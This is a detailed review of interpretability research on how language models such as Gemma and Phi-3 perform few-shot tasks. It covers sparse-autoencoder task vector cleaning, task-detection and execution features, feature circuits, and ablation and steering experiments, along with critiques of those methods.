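The first term of the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct output. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, times a constant $\lambda$, and it removes features that do little to improve the prediction. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a feature with a weight of 20 adds 0.2 to the loss. The feature is worth keeping only if it lowers the first term by more than 0.2, which means making the correct output about 22% more probable.

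The method did not work in Phi-3 when the group started from random weights. On Gemma 1 2B, it usually stops after 100 to 200 steps, or about 40 seconds.

The study covers 23 tasks. Most come from Todd and colleagues' collection and involve antonyms, capitals, plurals, verb forms, translation, or facts about people and places. Kharlapenko and colleagues added three in which the answer is the first, second or last item of a four-item list. They cleaned vectors at every layer of Gemma 1 2B, and the cleaned vectors did about as well as the originals until layer 14 of 18. They used layer 12 for most later work.

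They also varied $\lambda$ in Gemma 1 2B, Phi-3, and the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and found that values between 0.001 and 0.025 worked well. Cleaning consistently removed 50–80% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect on the loss. Inference-time optimisation rarely improved on the original task vector and almost always did worse than cleaning. In the forum report's Phi-3 experiments, the number of active features fell from about 100 to between 8 and 15.

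These results measure loss, so they can't be compared directly with the accuracies that Todd and colleagues reported. The scoring used 24 pairs held out from the optimisation, which guards against simple memorisation. There is also some evidence that cleaned vectors work outside their training setting. In Phi-3, a vector for translating single words from English to Spanish gave a loss of 18.1 on whole sentences, and cleaning lowered this to 14.7.

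Some dense, unreadable features survived cleaning in Phi-3, and removing them significantly hurt performance. The researchers themselves judged that a "large portion" of the rest were related to the task.

### Task-execution features

Among the surviving features, Kharlapenko and colleagues identified a kind they call task-execution features. In ordinary text, these are active where someone is doing the task, and their activation peaks on the token just before the one that completes it. In "hot and cold", for example, the antonym feature is active on "and", before the model has seen "cold".

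| Feature in Gemma 1 2B | Researchers' label | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 11618 | Antonyms | "both import and domestic" |
| 5579 | Translation into English | "joie de vivre (joy of life)" |
| 26987 | Translation from English | "the Four-Tails (四尾, Yonbi)" |
| 15554 | An "-ing" form comes next | "connecting with diverse people and seeking out" |
| 13458 | A person's occupation | "Philip Clarke, research fellow" |

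The SAE learned these features from general web text with no purpose-built few-shot prompts, which is good evidence that they are not artifacts of the cleaning procedure. The mechanism that makes the model predict an opposite after "hot →" also seems to operate in a sentence about imports.

The researchers then measured where in few-shot prompts these features are active. They added up each feature's activations on each type of token and divided by the feature's total activation. Averaged over the tasks, 89.8% of this "activation mass" was on arrows, 6.5% on outputs, 3.2% on inputs and 0.5% on newlines. Some of this concentration arises because the researchers found the features by starting from a vector collected at arrows. The result does rule out features that are active everywhere in the prompt. But a feature that only meant "this is an arrow" would have 100% of its activation mass on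 arrows, so this measurement can't show that the features represent particular tasks.

Some of these features may also represent something simpler than a task. The feature for turning present-tense verbs into the past tense was most active just before past-tense verbs that had no present-tense counterpart nearby. The forum report suggests that the feature means something like "predict the past tense next", but notes that web text may simply contain few such pairs. If the suggestion is right, the feature specifies what kind of word should come next, and other parts of the model must determine which word that is.

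Translation seems to need at least two features. The tasks of translating English into Italian, French and Spanish share one general feature for switching into a foreign language. (Kharlapenko and colleagues write "translation-to-English" here, but their label for the feature and the earlier forum report both describe translation from English.) This feature can't distinguish Spanish from Italian, so something else must supply the language. In the forum report's experiments, the cleaned vectors also contained features active on foreign text, and the researchers believe these features encode the target language. A direct test would be to swap one language feature for another and see whether the Spanish answers change to French.

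### Steering with one feature at a time

A cleaned vector is a sum of features, so its success doesn't show what each one contributes. To find out, Kharlapenko and colleagues gave Gemma 1 2B prompts with no worked examples, added a single feature's direction, scaled by 15, at the layer-12 arrow, and measured the loss on the correct answer. They tested every feature on every task, using 32 random pairs per task. They chose the factor of 15 from preliminary trials with hand-picked features.

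Most features that strongly helped one task did not significantly help unrelated tasks. Related tasks shared some features, especially in translation. A feature that helps only antonyms must encode something more specific than the answer's format. A feature for "one English word comes next" would also lower the loss on plurals and past tenses, because it would rule out most wrong answers to all three tasks.

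The published heatmap makes the pattern look cleaner than it is. Each score starts as the ratio

$$M(t,f) = \frac{L_{\text{steered}}}{L_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

for task $t$ and feature $f$, so a value below 1 is an improvement. The researchers then capped ratios at 1, which makes harm look the same as no effect. They rescaled the scores within each task to run from 0 to 1, with higher scores on the heatmap meaning more improvement, and set anything below 0.2 to zero. Finally, they left out features with a low maximum effect.

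The processing sets the top score on every task to 1, regardless of how much the best feature helps. Suppose steering with each of three features changes the loss on antonyms to 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3 times its unsteered value. Their scores after processing are 1, 0 and 0. If the ratios on another task are 0.95, 1.0 and 1.2, the scores are again 1, 0 and 0, although the best feature lowers the loss by only 5%.

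The version without rescaling and clipping supports the more modest claim that task vectors generally contain a few features that boost their own task, while the others have weaker and less specific effects. The cap also matters because, in the forum report's similar experiment, features often raised the loss on other tasks to several times its normal level. This is unsurprising, since a feature that pushes the model toward opposites ought to spoil a translation. "Task-specific" here therefore describes the tasks a feature helps, even though it can also harm others.

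In Gemma 2 2B, no single multiplier suited all the features. The researchers tried several between 30 and 300, kept the one that gave each feature its largest improvement on any task, and used it for that feature on all the other tasks. The features were about as task-specific as in Gemma 1, but tuning each feature to its best task somewhat favours that result.

A feature can have a convincing label and still steer poorly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), a study of the Gemma 2 models, separates features that describe the input from features that shape the output. Features with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively poor, even when they looked relevant to the concept. Cleaning selects features by their effect on the answer, so it favours those that shape the output. Their effects may still vary, since Hoang, Chatterjee and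 colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found that few features affect the output consistently across contexts.

### Does the model itself use these features?

Cleaning is a form of fine-tuning. It adjusts numbers until the model gives the right answers, so those answers are not evidence about how few-shot prompting works. The forum report itself rates the method's faithfulness to the original behaviour as "low".

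Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained a vector directly to raise the probability of correct answers, without taking anything from few-shot prompts. When they added it at the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model averaged 83.5% accuracy over seven tasks, including antonyms and capitals. Accuracy was about 37% with vectors extracted from few-shot prompts and slightly under 80% with ordinary few-shot prompting. At the fourth token of the prompt, the trained vector still reached 78.4%, while the extracted vectors scored below 3%. A vector can therefore make a model do a task well without being anything the model produces when it reads examples.

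Cleaned vectors share one of these suspicious properties. In Phi-3, they worked at much earlier layers than ordinary task vectors, which surprised the researchers.

There is a known way for such a result to mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patching along a single direction, in which a researcher copies the part of an activation that lies along that direction from one prompt's run into another's. Suppose that one direction differs between the two prompts but has no effect on later layers. Call it disconnected. Another direction could change the answer but has the same value on both prompts, so it is dormant. Neither explains the model's behaviour. Now patch along their sum:

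$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The difference along the first direction now changes the activation along the second, and the answer changes as if the researcher had found the variable that the model uses. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to find a real example in an MLP layer. Steering has a simpler version of this problem, because adding a dormant direction is enough to change the answer.

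The forum report raises this possibility and proposes checking it by picking the interpretable features by hand, tuning only their weights, and testing how well the resulting vector works. Three points count in the method's favour. Cleaning works in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely. It is also far more constrained than Yang and colleagues' training, because it builds its vector from SAE features and starts with those found in a real task vector. Finally, execution features are not dormant, since they are active on the arrows of real few-shot prompts.

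To follow up on the early-layer result, the group cleaned a Phi-3 task vector at layer 4, added it there, and looked at what appeared at layer 18. Of the 25 strongest features, 15 were also among the 25 strongest in the ordinary layer-18 task vector, and the task-related ones had become relatively stronger. They took this as a sign that cleaning may exploit the model's own way of forming the vector. This is suggestive, but Yang and colleagues' trained vectors also moved later activations toward their few-shot pattern on the measures they tracked, and any vector that leads to the right answer may have to do this to some extent. The layer-18 result is therefore better evidence that the later features are part of how the model reaches the answer than that the layer-4 vector is like one the model would form itself.

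Steering in the opposite direction gave the least favourable result. If the model relies on the antonym feature, steering against it in a normal few-shot prompt should hurt performance on antonyms and have little effect on most other tasks. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this on 16 prompts per task, each with 32 examples, by subtracting a feature's direction at every arrow at once. They measured accuracy because loss can keep rising indefinitely if the steering is too strong. A single multiplier no longer suited all the features, so they tried values from 1 to 30 and for each feature chose one that lowered accuracy by at least 0.1 on at least one task.

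Some execution features had the expected effect, but overall the harm was much less task-specific than the benefit had been. Features with no clear connection to any task also caused substantial harm. The researchers concluded that steering alone may not be enough to analyse the mechanism.

One possible reason is redundancy. They often saw several competing execution features for the same task, so suppressing one might do little until the suppression was strong enough to disrupt the model generally. The test is also crude. Subtracting a multiple of a direction can push the activation well past zero, into states the model never normally reaches, and they did this at 32 or more positions at once. Setting the feature to zero would be a fairer test of whether the model needs it.

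The positive results show that execution features are enough to induce much of a task, but the evidence that the model depends on them is weaker. However, when Kharlapenko and colleagues ablated features that mark the task in finished examples, the matching execution features became less active. This is their one result from unsteered few-shot processing that optimisation could not easily have created.

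## How does the model work out the task from the examples?

In "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the execution feature for antonyms is active at the final arrow, but the evidence for the task appears earlier, at "cold" and "small". The model has to detect that those pairs are opposites, and attention has to carry that information to the final arrow. To find the features involved, Kharlapenko and colleagues built sparse feature circuits in Gemma 1 2B. Marks and colleagues had developed this method in Pythia-70M, which has about one-thirtieth as many parameters. The original version did not work on few-shot prompts, so Kharlapenko and colleagues modified it.

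They also had to train their own dictionaries. Each of the 18 layers got an SAE for the residual stream, an SAE for the attention output and a transcoder for the MLP. Training them all took about a week of computing.

### Adapting the method to few-shot prompts

The first change concerns what counts as a node. Marks and colleagues scored each feature separately at each position when all their prompts followed one template, and summed its effects over all positions when they didn't. Neither method suits few-shot prompts well, because position 14 may be an input in one prompt and an arrow in the next, and summing over positions would mix a feature's effect on arrows with its effect on outputs.

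Kharlapenko and colleagues chose something in between. They sorted tokens into six roles: the opening instruction ("Follow the pattern:"), inputs, arrows, outputs, newlines, and leftover tokens from words that span several. A node is one feature in one role, so a feature active on both "cold" and "small" is a single output node. For feature $i$ and role $r$, the score is

$$S(i,r) = \sum_{t \in r} f_i(t)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i(t)}$$

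where $f_i(t)$ is the feature's activation at token $t$ and $m$ is the metric. This is attribution patching with zero as the replacement value, and it estimates how far $m$ would fall if the feature were zero at every token in that role. The sum can hide things. If a feature adds 0.3 to the metric through "cold" and subtracts 0.3 through "small", its score is zero.

The second change was to the metric. The obvious choice is the log-probability of the last answer, "slow". When they tried it, features related to the task often got large negative scores on the earlier pairs. They suspected that the gradient was fading on its way back through the prompt, or that copying mattered more than the task for the last prediction, since a long few-shot prompt is very repetitive. They therefore scored every pair except the first, which has no example before it. Up to a constant factor, the metric for a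 prompt with $n$ pairs is

$$m = \sum_{k=2}^{n} \log p(y_k \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k)$$

With this metric, "small" is both an answer to predict and an example for the next pair, and the model carries out the task at almost every arrow.

Finally, they replaced missing nodes with zero, whereas Marks and colleagues had used averages in their faithfulness tests. They chose zero because SAE features are zero most of the time. Unlike averages over antonym prompts, zeros also can't reintroduce information about the task.

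However, setting all of a model's features to zero removes far more than its ability to do the task. Some nodes in a circuit may only restore ordinary functions, such as predicting an English word at all, and these nodes also raise the faithfulness score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six separate choices that define an ablation, including the replacement value, and notes that every earlier study it compares used a different combination.

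In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) offer some reassurance by comparing how much accuracy models lost under zero and average ablation. The two losses had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of neurons. But they did not make this comparison for SAE features, and their tasks included addition and multiple-choice questions.

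### Task-detection features

The circuits contained execution features, as expected, and a second kind with large indirect effects, which Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-detection features. These are active on the token that completes a task, such as "cold" in "hot and cold", one token after the execution features are.

In few-shot prompts, 96.8% of the detection features' activation mass was on output tokens and 3.2% on inputs, with almost nothing on arrows. The features also respond to ordinary web text:

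| Feature in Gemma 1 2B | Researchers' label | Text that activates it |
|---|---|---|
| 11050 | Antonyms | "Soluble Fiber and 3 grams of Insoluble Fiber" |
| 31123 | Translation into English | "Tres Fronteras (Three Borders)" |
| 8446 | "-ing" form | "by sending our help desk" |
| 11459 | Country | "Bulgaria's president" |
| 26436 | Journalist | "a technology journalist and consultant" |

Some of these features detect only the kind of answer the examples contain, not the relation between input and output, though that is often enough to pick out a familiar task. The country feature responds to "Bulgaria's president", where nothing maps a place to the country it is in. The group's forum report, *Extracting SAE task features for in-context learning*, similarly describes a capital-city detector that is active on capitals even when the text never mentions their countries. The antonym feature,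 however, seems to depend on both halves of a pair, since "Insoluble" is an opposite only because "Soluble" came before it.

To test whether detection features affect the answer, the researchers used a prompt containing the literal text "X → Y", a finished example that carried no information about the task, followed by a real query such as "fast →". They added a detection feature's direction at "Y" and measured the loss on the correct answer to the query. Since the model answers at the final arrow, the added vector can change the answer only if attention carries its effect from "Y" to the arrow.

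It worked best at layers 10 and 11 and clearly worse at later layers. This fits the idea that the information has to leave the output tokens before the execution features become active at layer 12. The researchers used layer 11 for their main analysis, which leaves one attention block and one MLP between the detection and execution features. Most detection features helped their own task and closely related ones, although the published heatmap is rescaled in the same way as the one for execution features, which makes the results look better.

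To find candidates for this test, the researchers used task vector cleaning, this time on vectors averaged over output tokens. According to the forum report, the original vectors usually had no effect when added at "Y", but the cleaned ones often did. The usual doubt about cleaning is weaker here because the researchers first noticed detection features in their circuit analysis, which doesn't use this kind of optimisation.

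### From detection to execution

Kharlapenko and colleagues published one antonym circuit in detail. Applied to the running example, it goes as follows.

1. At "cold" and "small", detection feature 11050 becomes active.
2. Attention moves information from these tokens to later arrows. There it appears as a single attention-output feature with a large indirect effect.
3. That feature contributes to transcoder features at the arrows, which stand for part of the MLP's computation.
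4. Execution features in the residual stream at the arrows become active and push the model towards an opposite.

The researchers picked this small part out of a much larger circuit because it had high indirect effects. They estimated the connections from gradients and did not check them by ablating the edges one by one. The attention SAE reads the combined output of all the heads in a layer, so step 2 shows what arrived at the arrow but not which head carried it there.

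They did test the overall link from detection to execution. For each task, they took the detection feature and the execution feature with the strongest steering effects. Then, for every combination of tasks, they removed the detection feature's direction from the model's activations, held all attention patterns at their original values, and measured how far the execution feature fell wherever it had been active.

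Removing a detection feature substantially reduced the activity of the matching execution feature. The translation tasks affected one another strongly, which suggests that they share much of the same mechanism.

Because the test holds attention fixed, removing the detection feature can change only what an attention head passes on. If the feature also helps the head attend to "cold", the test misses that. The test also measures effects only as far as the execution features, so it does not show how much worse the final answers became.

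Two tasks had unusually weak links: *person_profession*, where the model names a person's profession, and *present_simple_gerund*, where it turns a verb into its "-ing" form. Kharlapenko and colleagues leave both for further investigation, but their appendix suggests a reason for the first. The strongest detector for professions is the journalist feature, so removing it should have little effect on examples about footballers or politicians. They report that for some tasks the dictionary had split detection among several features for particular words, and no single feature combined them before the execution features became active. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their SAEs.

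The "-ing" case may be similar. In nearly all the published snippets for its detector, the verb follows "by", as in "by sharing" or "by adding". A feature that specific could easily contribute little when the model reads "run → running", though this is a guess from a handful of snippets.

### How large and how specific are the circuits?

To measure faithfulness, the researchers estimated node effects on one batch of prompts for a task and ran the ablations on another. Circuits of about 500 nodes reached an average faithfulness of 0.6 across tasks, but 500 nodes is far too many for a person to read as an explanation. When they limited the ablation to layers 11 and 12, between 10 and 60 nodes were enough for the same score.

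The researchers also ran the reverse test, removing the top nodes and leaving everything else. Marks and colleagues could destroy subject-verb agreement by removing a few nodes, but in this study similar damage required removing several hundred. The redundancy the researchers saw among execution features seems to extend to the rest of the circuit, including detection features.

For each task, the researchers ablated the highest-scoring nodes until faithfulness fell to 0.3, then tested the model on all the other tasks. Most of the harm was limited to the target task. The exceptions were related tasks, where ablating the nodes for one also harmed the other, such as different translation tasks, or naming a person's language and naming a place's language.

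This experiment only sets features to zero, so it is better evidence than the negative steering experiments that the model depends on task-specific features. But a feature can be specific to a task without representing the task. For example, features for the names of languages would matter for both language tasks and little else, so removing them would produce the same pattern of damage even if they only helped the model write the answer.

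Li and Subramani found a similar degree of separation between the circuits for six quite different tasks in Gemma 2 2B. Removing a task's own SAE-feature circuit reduced accuracy more than removing another task's circuit did, by an average of 28.3% of the original accuracy. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks showed no such gap.

They also built a separate circuit for every prompt and measured how much of it consisted of nodes that recurred in at least half of the prompts for that task. The median was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks with one scoring method, 3.9% for neurons, and only slightly higher for SAE features. A circuit averaged over many prompts may therefore describe no individual prompt very well. Grouping tokens by role probably makes few-shot circuits more consistent than this, but Kharlapenko and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

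### What the search left out

The search covered only layers 10 to 17 of the model's 18 layers (numbered from 0), because earlier layers mostly process individual tokens and the effect estimates for them were poor.

Grouping by role leaves so few active nodes in each layer that the researchers could remove each one in turn and compare the real effect with the estimate. The correlation was fairly low before layer 6. For attention-output and transcoder features, the estimates became adequate only in the last third of the model. The attention feature in the antonym circuit sits around the start of that last third, so its place in the circuit is less certain than the link between detection and execution, which the researchers tested by ablation.

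They suggest that their SAEs, the difficulty of the task or the grouping of tokens could be responsible. The gradient method could also be responsible. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar (2025) compared attribution patching with real interventions on MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large and found a correlation of 0.006. Their own method, which changes the rules for passing scores backward through the network, reached 0.956. The choice of method also changes which nodes are included in a circuit. When Li and Subramani used two methods on the same task, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks shared only 23% of their combined nodes.

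The 0.6 figure is also hard to interpret because Kharlapenko and colleagues do not specify whether the layers before 10 and the error nodes stayed intact during the faithfulness test. The early layers almost certainly did, because a circuit confined to layers 10 to 17 could hardly score 0.6 if it received nothing from the layers below. In that case, whatever those layers do to recognise "hot → cold" as a pair of opposites contributes to the score without counting towards the 500 nodes.

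How the test treated the error nodes is harder to guess, since the appendix lists them among the nodes that receive scores but that doesn't show whether they stayed in place. If they all did, information that the dictionaries failed to capture could still flow through the model. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that a worse SAE's circuits can then reach a given faithfulness with fewer features, because the SAE leaves more in its error node. If the test removed the error nodes, 0.6 would be a much more impressive result.

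### Do the examples inform one another?

Putting "cold" and "small" into one output node hides whether the model processes each example separately. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) kept the examples separate, studying Gemma 2 2B on five tasks. They blocked chosen routes between positions by replacing the activations available to attention along each route with those from a prompt of random words.

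They first left in place only the routes from each input to its own output, from each output to the final separator, and from the query to the final separator. This is the simplest version of the detection-and-execution account. With only these routes, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on capitalising words and naming capitals. With ten examples, adding routes between the examples brought every task to at least 90%.

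The route from outputs to the final separator carried information about the task. Swapping in activations from other valid examples of the same task did not hurt performance, so the route does not need to carry particular words. Swapping in mismatched pairs, such as France with London, ruined performance on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, naming an athlete's sport, the right kinds of words were enough even when mismatched. A detector that responds to any capital city would therefore not be enough for the capitals task, at least in this model.

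The links between examples matter most when some examples are ambiguous. "Put → put" could be an example of either forming the past tense or copying the word. When seven of the ten examples were ambiguous in this way, the full model still gave the right past tense 95% of the time, but the version that handled each example separately fell from its usual 93% to 56%, mostly because it copied the query.

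Bakalova and colleagues found that when a prompt mixes clear and ambiguous examples, the clear ones carry the decisive information about the task. They carry it properly only if the model has processed them alongside the ambiguous ones. Performance dropped drastically when the clear examples' activations were replaced with ones from a prompt of only clear examples. Replacing the ambiguous examples' activations with ones from a prompt of only ambiguous examples made little difference, which suggests that the clear examples don't help mainly by correcting the ambiguous ones.

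Most of this exchange between examples happens in the lower half of the network, below the layers that Kharlapenko and colleagues searched. Their circuit starts at layer 10, so it can't show how detection features form, which their forum report listed as an open question.

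## What happens when the answer must be taken from the prompt itself?

To complete "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model needs the examples only to work out the task, because it already learned in training that "slow" is the opposite of "fast". Most of the tasks in the last two sections are like this. In other tasks, such as picking an item from a list, the answer exists only in the prompt, so the model has to find it there.

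Hoang and colleagues looked for SAE features behind tasks of this kind in Gemma 2 2B. They used four tasks, with prompts like these (shortened here):

| Task | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | attorney impair georgia enlarged … attorney impair georgia | enlarged |
| Arbitrary word-to-label rules | age smell produce → find, drop yes names → our, force smell produce → | find |
| Fictional rule completion | Every storpist is a stopin. … Siomdu is a storpist. Every storpist is a | stopin |
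| Few-shot translation | chair → Stuhl, ring → Ring, apple → | Apfel |

Translation is a mixed case. The examples set the task, but "Apfel" comes from training, as "slow" does.

The rule task comes from a reasoning benchmark that uses made-up words. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, designed the other three tasks. They built the copying and labelling prompts from random words because such sequences are almost certainly absent from the training data, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Every Pythia model they tested with at least 410 million parameters copied correctly at least 93% of the time. But accuracy fell in models of every size when the prompts used rarer tokens, so copying is not fully independent of training. This counts against Olsson and colleagues' view that copying works whatever the tokens are.

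Models also seem to use partly separate attention heads for literal copying and for tasks that need stored knowledge. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) removed one set of heads from Llama 2 7B. The model could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate and give antonyms. Removing another set impaired translation and antonyms but not copying.

### Finding features for an operation

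Hoang and colleagues wanted to find features that represent an operation, such as copying, rather than particular words. For each task they generated 1,000 prompt families, each with a fixed set of examples or rules and 50 different queries. They discarded any prompts the model answered incorrectly, leaving 50,000 correctly answered prompts per task.

They then encoded the residual stream at the final token after layer 12. They selected only features that were active on at least 90% of all prompts and on at least 90% of the queries in at least 90% of the families. This rule would exclude a feature for the word "enlarged", which few prompts involve, but should keep a feature that the model uses whenever it copies.

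They applied the rule to three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. The first uses ReLU, and the second, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the strongest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The third, Matryoshka Batch TopK, applies that limit across a batch of tokens. It is also trained so that smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one reconstruct the model's activation on their own. The rule selected between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and SAE.

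Some features recur across tasks. The published overlap scores imply that four of the TopK SAE's five copying features are also among its nine word-label features. In the Matryoshka SAE, the word-label task shares eight of its 14 features with translation and eight with the fictional rules. The ReLU SAE's features overlap much less. Hoang and colleagues suggest that the shared features may support something common to many kinds of in-context learning.

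That is possible, but the rule doesn't require a feature to be inactive elsewhere. Some of the shared features could be dense features that are active on most text, or could respond to something as general as "an answer comes next".

None of the selected features are among the thousands that the researchers linked to a stored-fact task, naming the country a city is in. This is limited evidence of a separate mechanism, because the method used for the fact task would tend to miss any feature with about the same activation on every prompt. The researchers looked for features that change the country named when their values are copied from one city's prompt to another's, and copying a nearly identical value would change almost nothing.

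The 90% rule also excludes features that copy particular words. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found hundreds of these features. One, from a two-layer model, is active on the second "black" in "blackboard: shared black" and promotes "board". Gemma 2 2B may do some of its copying through features like this.

### Removing the features

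To test whether the selected features matter, the researchers set all of a task's selected features to zero at the final token and measured accuracy, which started at 100%. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that poor reconstruction could not lower accuracy. As a control, they zeroed 20 random sets of the same size, made up of features that were active about as often and as strongly.

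| Task | SAE | Features removed | Accuracy | Average accuracy, random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Copying | TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Copying | Matryoshka | 4 | 64.3% | 95.8% |
| Word-label rules | ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| Word-label rules | TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Word-label rules | Matryoshka | 14 | 19.9% | 94.7% |
| Fictional rules | ReLU | 78 | 71.3% | 94.4% |
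| Fictional rules | TopK | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Fictional rules | Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |
| Translation | ReLU | 27 | 89.9% | 98.7% |
| Translation | TopK | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |
| Translation | Matryoshka | 16 | 66.0% | 97.5% |

Removing the selected features did more damage than removing random ones in all 12 cases. This is good evidence that the model depends on the selected features as groups, but it doesn't show that each one is necessary.

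The 18.4% for word-label rules is surprisingly low. If a prompt has only two labels, as in the example above, a model could score about 50% by guessing between them. If most of the prompts had two labels, removing the nine TopK features must often have stopped the model from answering with either one.

The results also depend heavily on which SAE is used. Removing five ReLU features lowered performance on the copying task by only 4.3 percentage points, while removing five TopK features lowered it by 34.9. Both SAEs decompose the same activations in the same model, so the difference must come from how they decompose them. The ReLU SAE may spread the relevant information over features that are each active on fewer than 90% of prompts, or leave more of it in its reconstruction error, which the ablation added back. The TopK result shows that the final token's state at layer 12 matters for copying,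 although the ReLU result alone might have suggested that it hardly does.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, found a similar problem with much simpler features, each tied to a single token. They tested whether removing such a feature lowers that token's logit more than removing a comparable feature. In Gemma 3 1B, it did in 9 of 26 layers with one family of SAEs and in 18 of 25 with another. In Gemma 2 2B, results from the same two families agreed almost completely. Cho and colleagues advise researchers to repeat their ablations whenever they change the SAE.

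### Does a feature shift the output the same way each time?

Hoang and colleagues next removed one feature at a time and recorded how the model's logits changed. For feature $j$ on prompt $c$, the change is

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi(\hat h_{j\downarrow}^{(c)}) - \phi(\bar h^{(c)})$$

where $\bar h^{(c)}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, $\hat h_{j\downarrow}^{(c)}$ is the same reconstruction without feature $j$, and $\phi$ runs the rest of the model and returns the logits. Both runs use the reconstruction, so feature $j$ is the only difference between them.

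They collected these vectors of logit changes from up to 64 prompts per feature and rescaled each to a length of 1. Calling the rescaled vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, they computed the average similarity between pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

A score of 1 means that removing the feature shifts the output in the same direction on every prompt. A feature counted as having a single direction only if it scored at least 0.8 and met other conditions. If it failed, the researchers tested for looser patterns, such as two opposite directions, several clusters, or variation within a few dimensions.

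There were 239 selections, counting a feature once for each task that selected it. Only three had a single direction, and three more varied within a few dimensions. Another 74 were diffuse, with changes scattered over many directions. The remaining 159 had undefined geometry because the tests ran but the results fitted none of the categories. So consistent effects were rare. Diffuse selections made up most of the 80 that fitted a category, but only 31% of the total.

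The rescaling adds some doubt, because it gives tiny changes as much weight as large ones. If several features do the same job, removing one might barely change the answer, and the direction of that small change would be poor evidence of what the feature does.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether simple statistics, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features, could predict which features have consistent effects. The study covered 300 features in each of four models, and the predictions were weakest in Gemma 2 2B.

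### Copying "apple" and copying "car"

According to Hoang and colleagues, the effects are scattered because a copying feature has to help with a different word each time. As an invented example, suppose that removing such a feature lowers the correct answer's logit by 2 and changes nothing else.

| | Change in "apple" | Change in "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt where the answer is "apple" | −2 | 0 |
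| Prompt where the answer is "car" | 0 | −2 |
| Average | −1 | −1 |

The two changes are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. With 50 prompts and 50 different answers, the average change for each word would be only −0.04. The feature would seem to do almost nothing, even though it added 2 to the correct answer's logit on every prompt.

A feature whose direction is fixed at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B can help produce different words in different prompts, because the 13 later layers process it together with everything else at that position. A later component might use the feature as a signal to output whatever word the model has retrieved. Hoang and colleagues call such features pointer-like, after pointers in programming, which store the location of a value instead of the value itself.

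The explanation is plausible, but the selection rule makes the result less surprising. A feature active on nearly every prompt could hardly be useful if it always promoted the same word, because the prompts have many different answers. The "board" feature might well have had a single direction, but the 90% rule would have excluded it.

Changing answers can't be the whole explanation either, because features for stored facts rarely had a single direction. In the city-country task, only 25 of the 10,632 features with enough data (0.2%) did, compared with 1.3% of the pointer-like selections. The two groups differed more on looser patterns. Between 14% and 36% of the fact features, depending on the SAE, had effects that were at least roughly low-dimensional, compared with three of the 239 pointer-like selections (1.3%). Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a feature for "France" could promote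 rival countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

### Judging features by steering

Hoang and colleagues conclude that a fixed steering vector may not be enough to control operations like copying. Whether it is enough depends on the goal. A copying feature is no use for promoting one chosen word, but it might still help the model give the correct word for each prompt. Todd and colleagues' antonym vector is the same for every prompt, yet the model produces a different antonym each time. When Kharlapenko and colleagues steered with execution features, they measured the loss on each prompt's correct answer. This loss can fall even if the logits change differently each time. The same kind of measure works on the invented example, where removing the feature lowers the correct answer's logit by 2 on both prompts.

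This is probably why the translation results don't contradict each other. None of Hoang and colleagues' 57 selections for translation had a single direction, but Kharlapenko and colleagues found features in an older Gemma model that helped with several translation tasks.

Dong and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama model prompts such as "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the task is to switch the case. The model could often do two-way tasks like this with ordinary few-shot prompts, but with a fixed task vector it scored about 50%, no better than chance.

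The usual steering test, which uses prompts with no examples, is also unsuitable for many tasks whose answers come only from the prompt. In the word-label task, removing the examples removes the answer, so even a perfect feature for the operation would fail. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* bases its output score on another common check, which compares the tokens a feature directly promotes with its effect on the generated text. A copying feature has no fixed tokens to promote, so it would probably score badly however much the answer depended on it.

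Researchers also cannot rely only on when a feature is active. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved under broad assumptions that the relationship between a feature's activation and a behaviour does not generally determine what altering the feature will do. They also tested this in four models by removing single features. When removal had any effect, predictions based on that relationship were right about whether the answer became more or less likely only 17–35% of the time, compared with 91–97% for predictions from the gradient on each prompt. For pointer-like features, this favours using ablations or gradients to measure the effect on each prompt's own answer.

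### One layer and one position

Hoang and colleagues studied one fairly small model, at one layer and only at the final token, so they could not have found anything like task-detection features, which are active earlier in the prompt. In the copying task, they would also have missed a feature on the first "enlarged" that recorded which words came before it.

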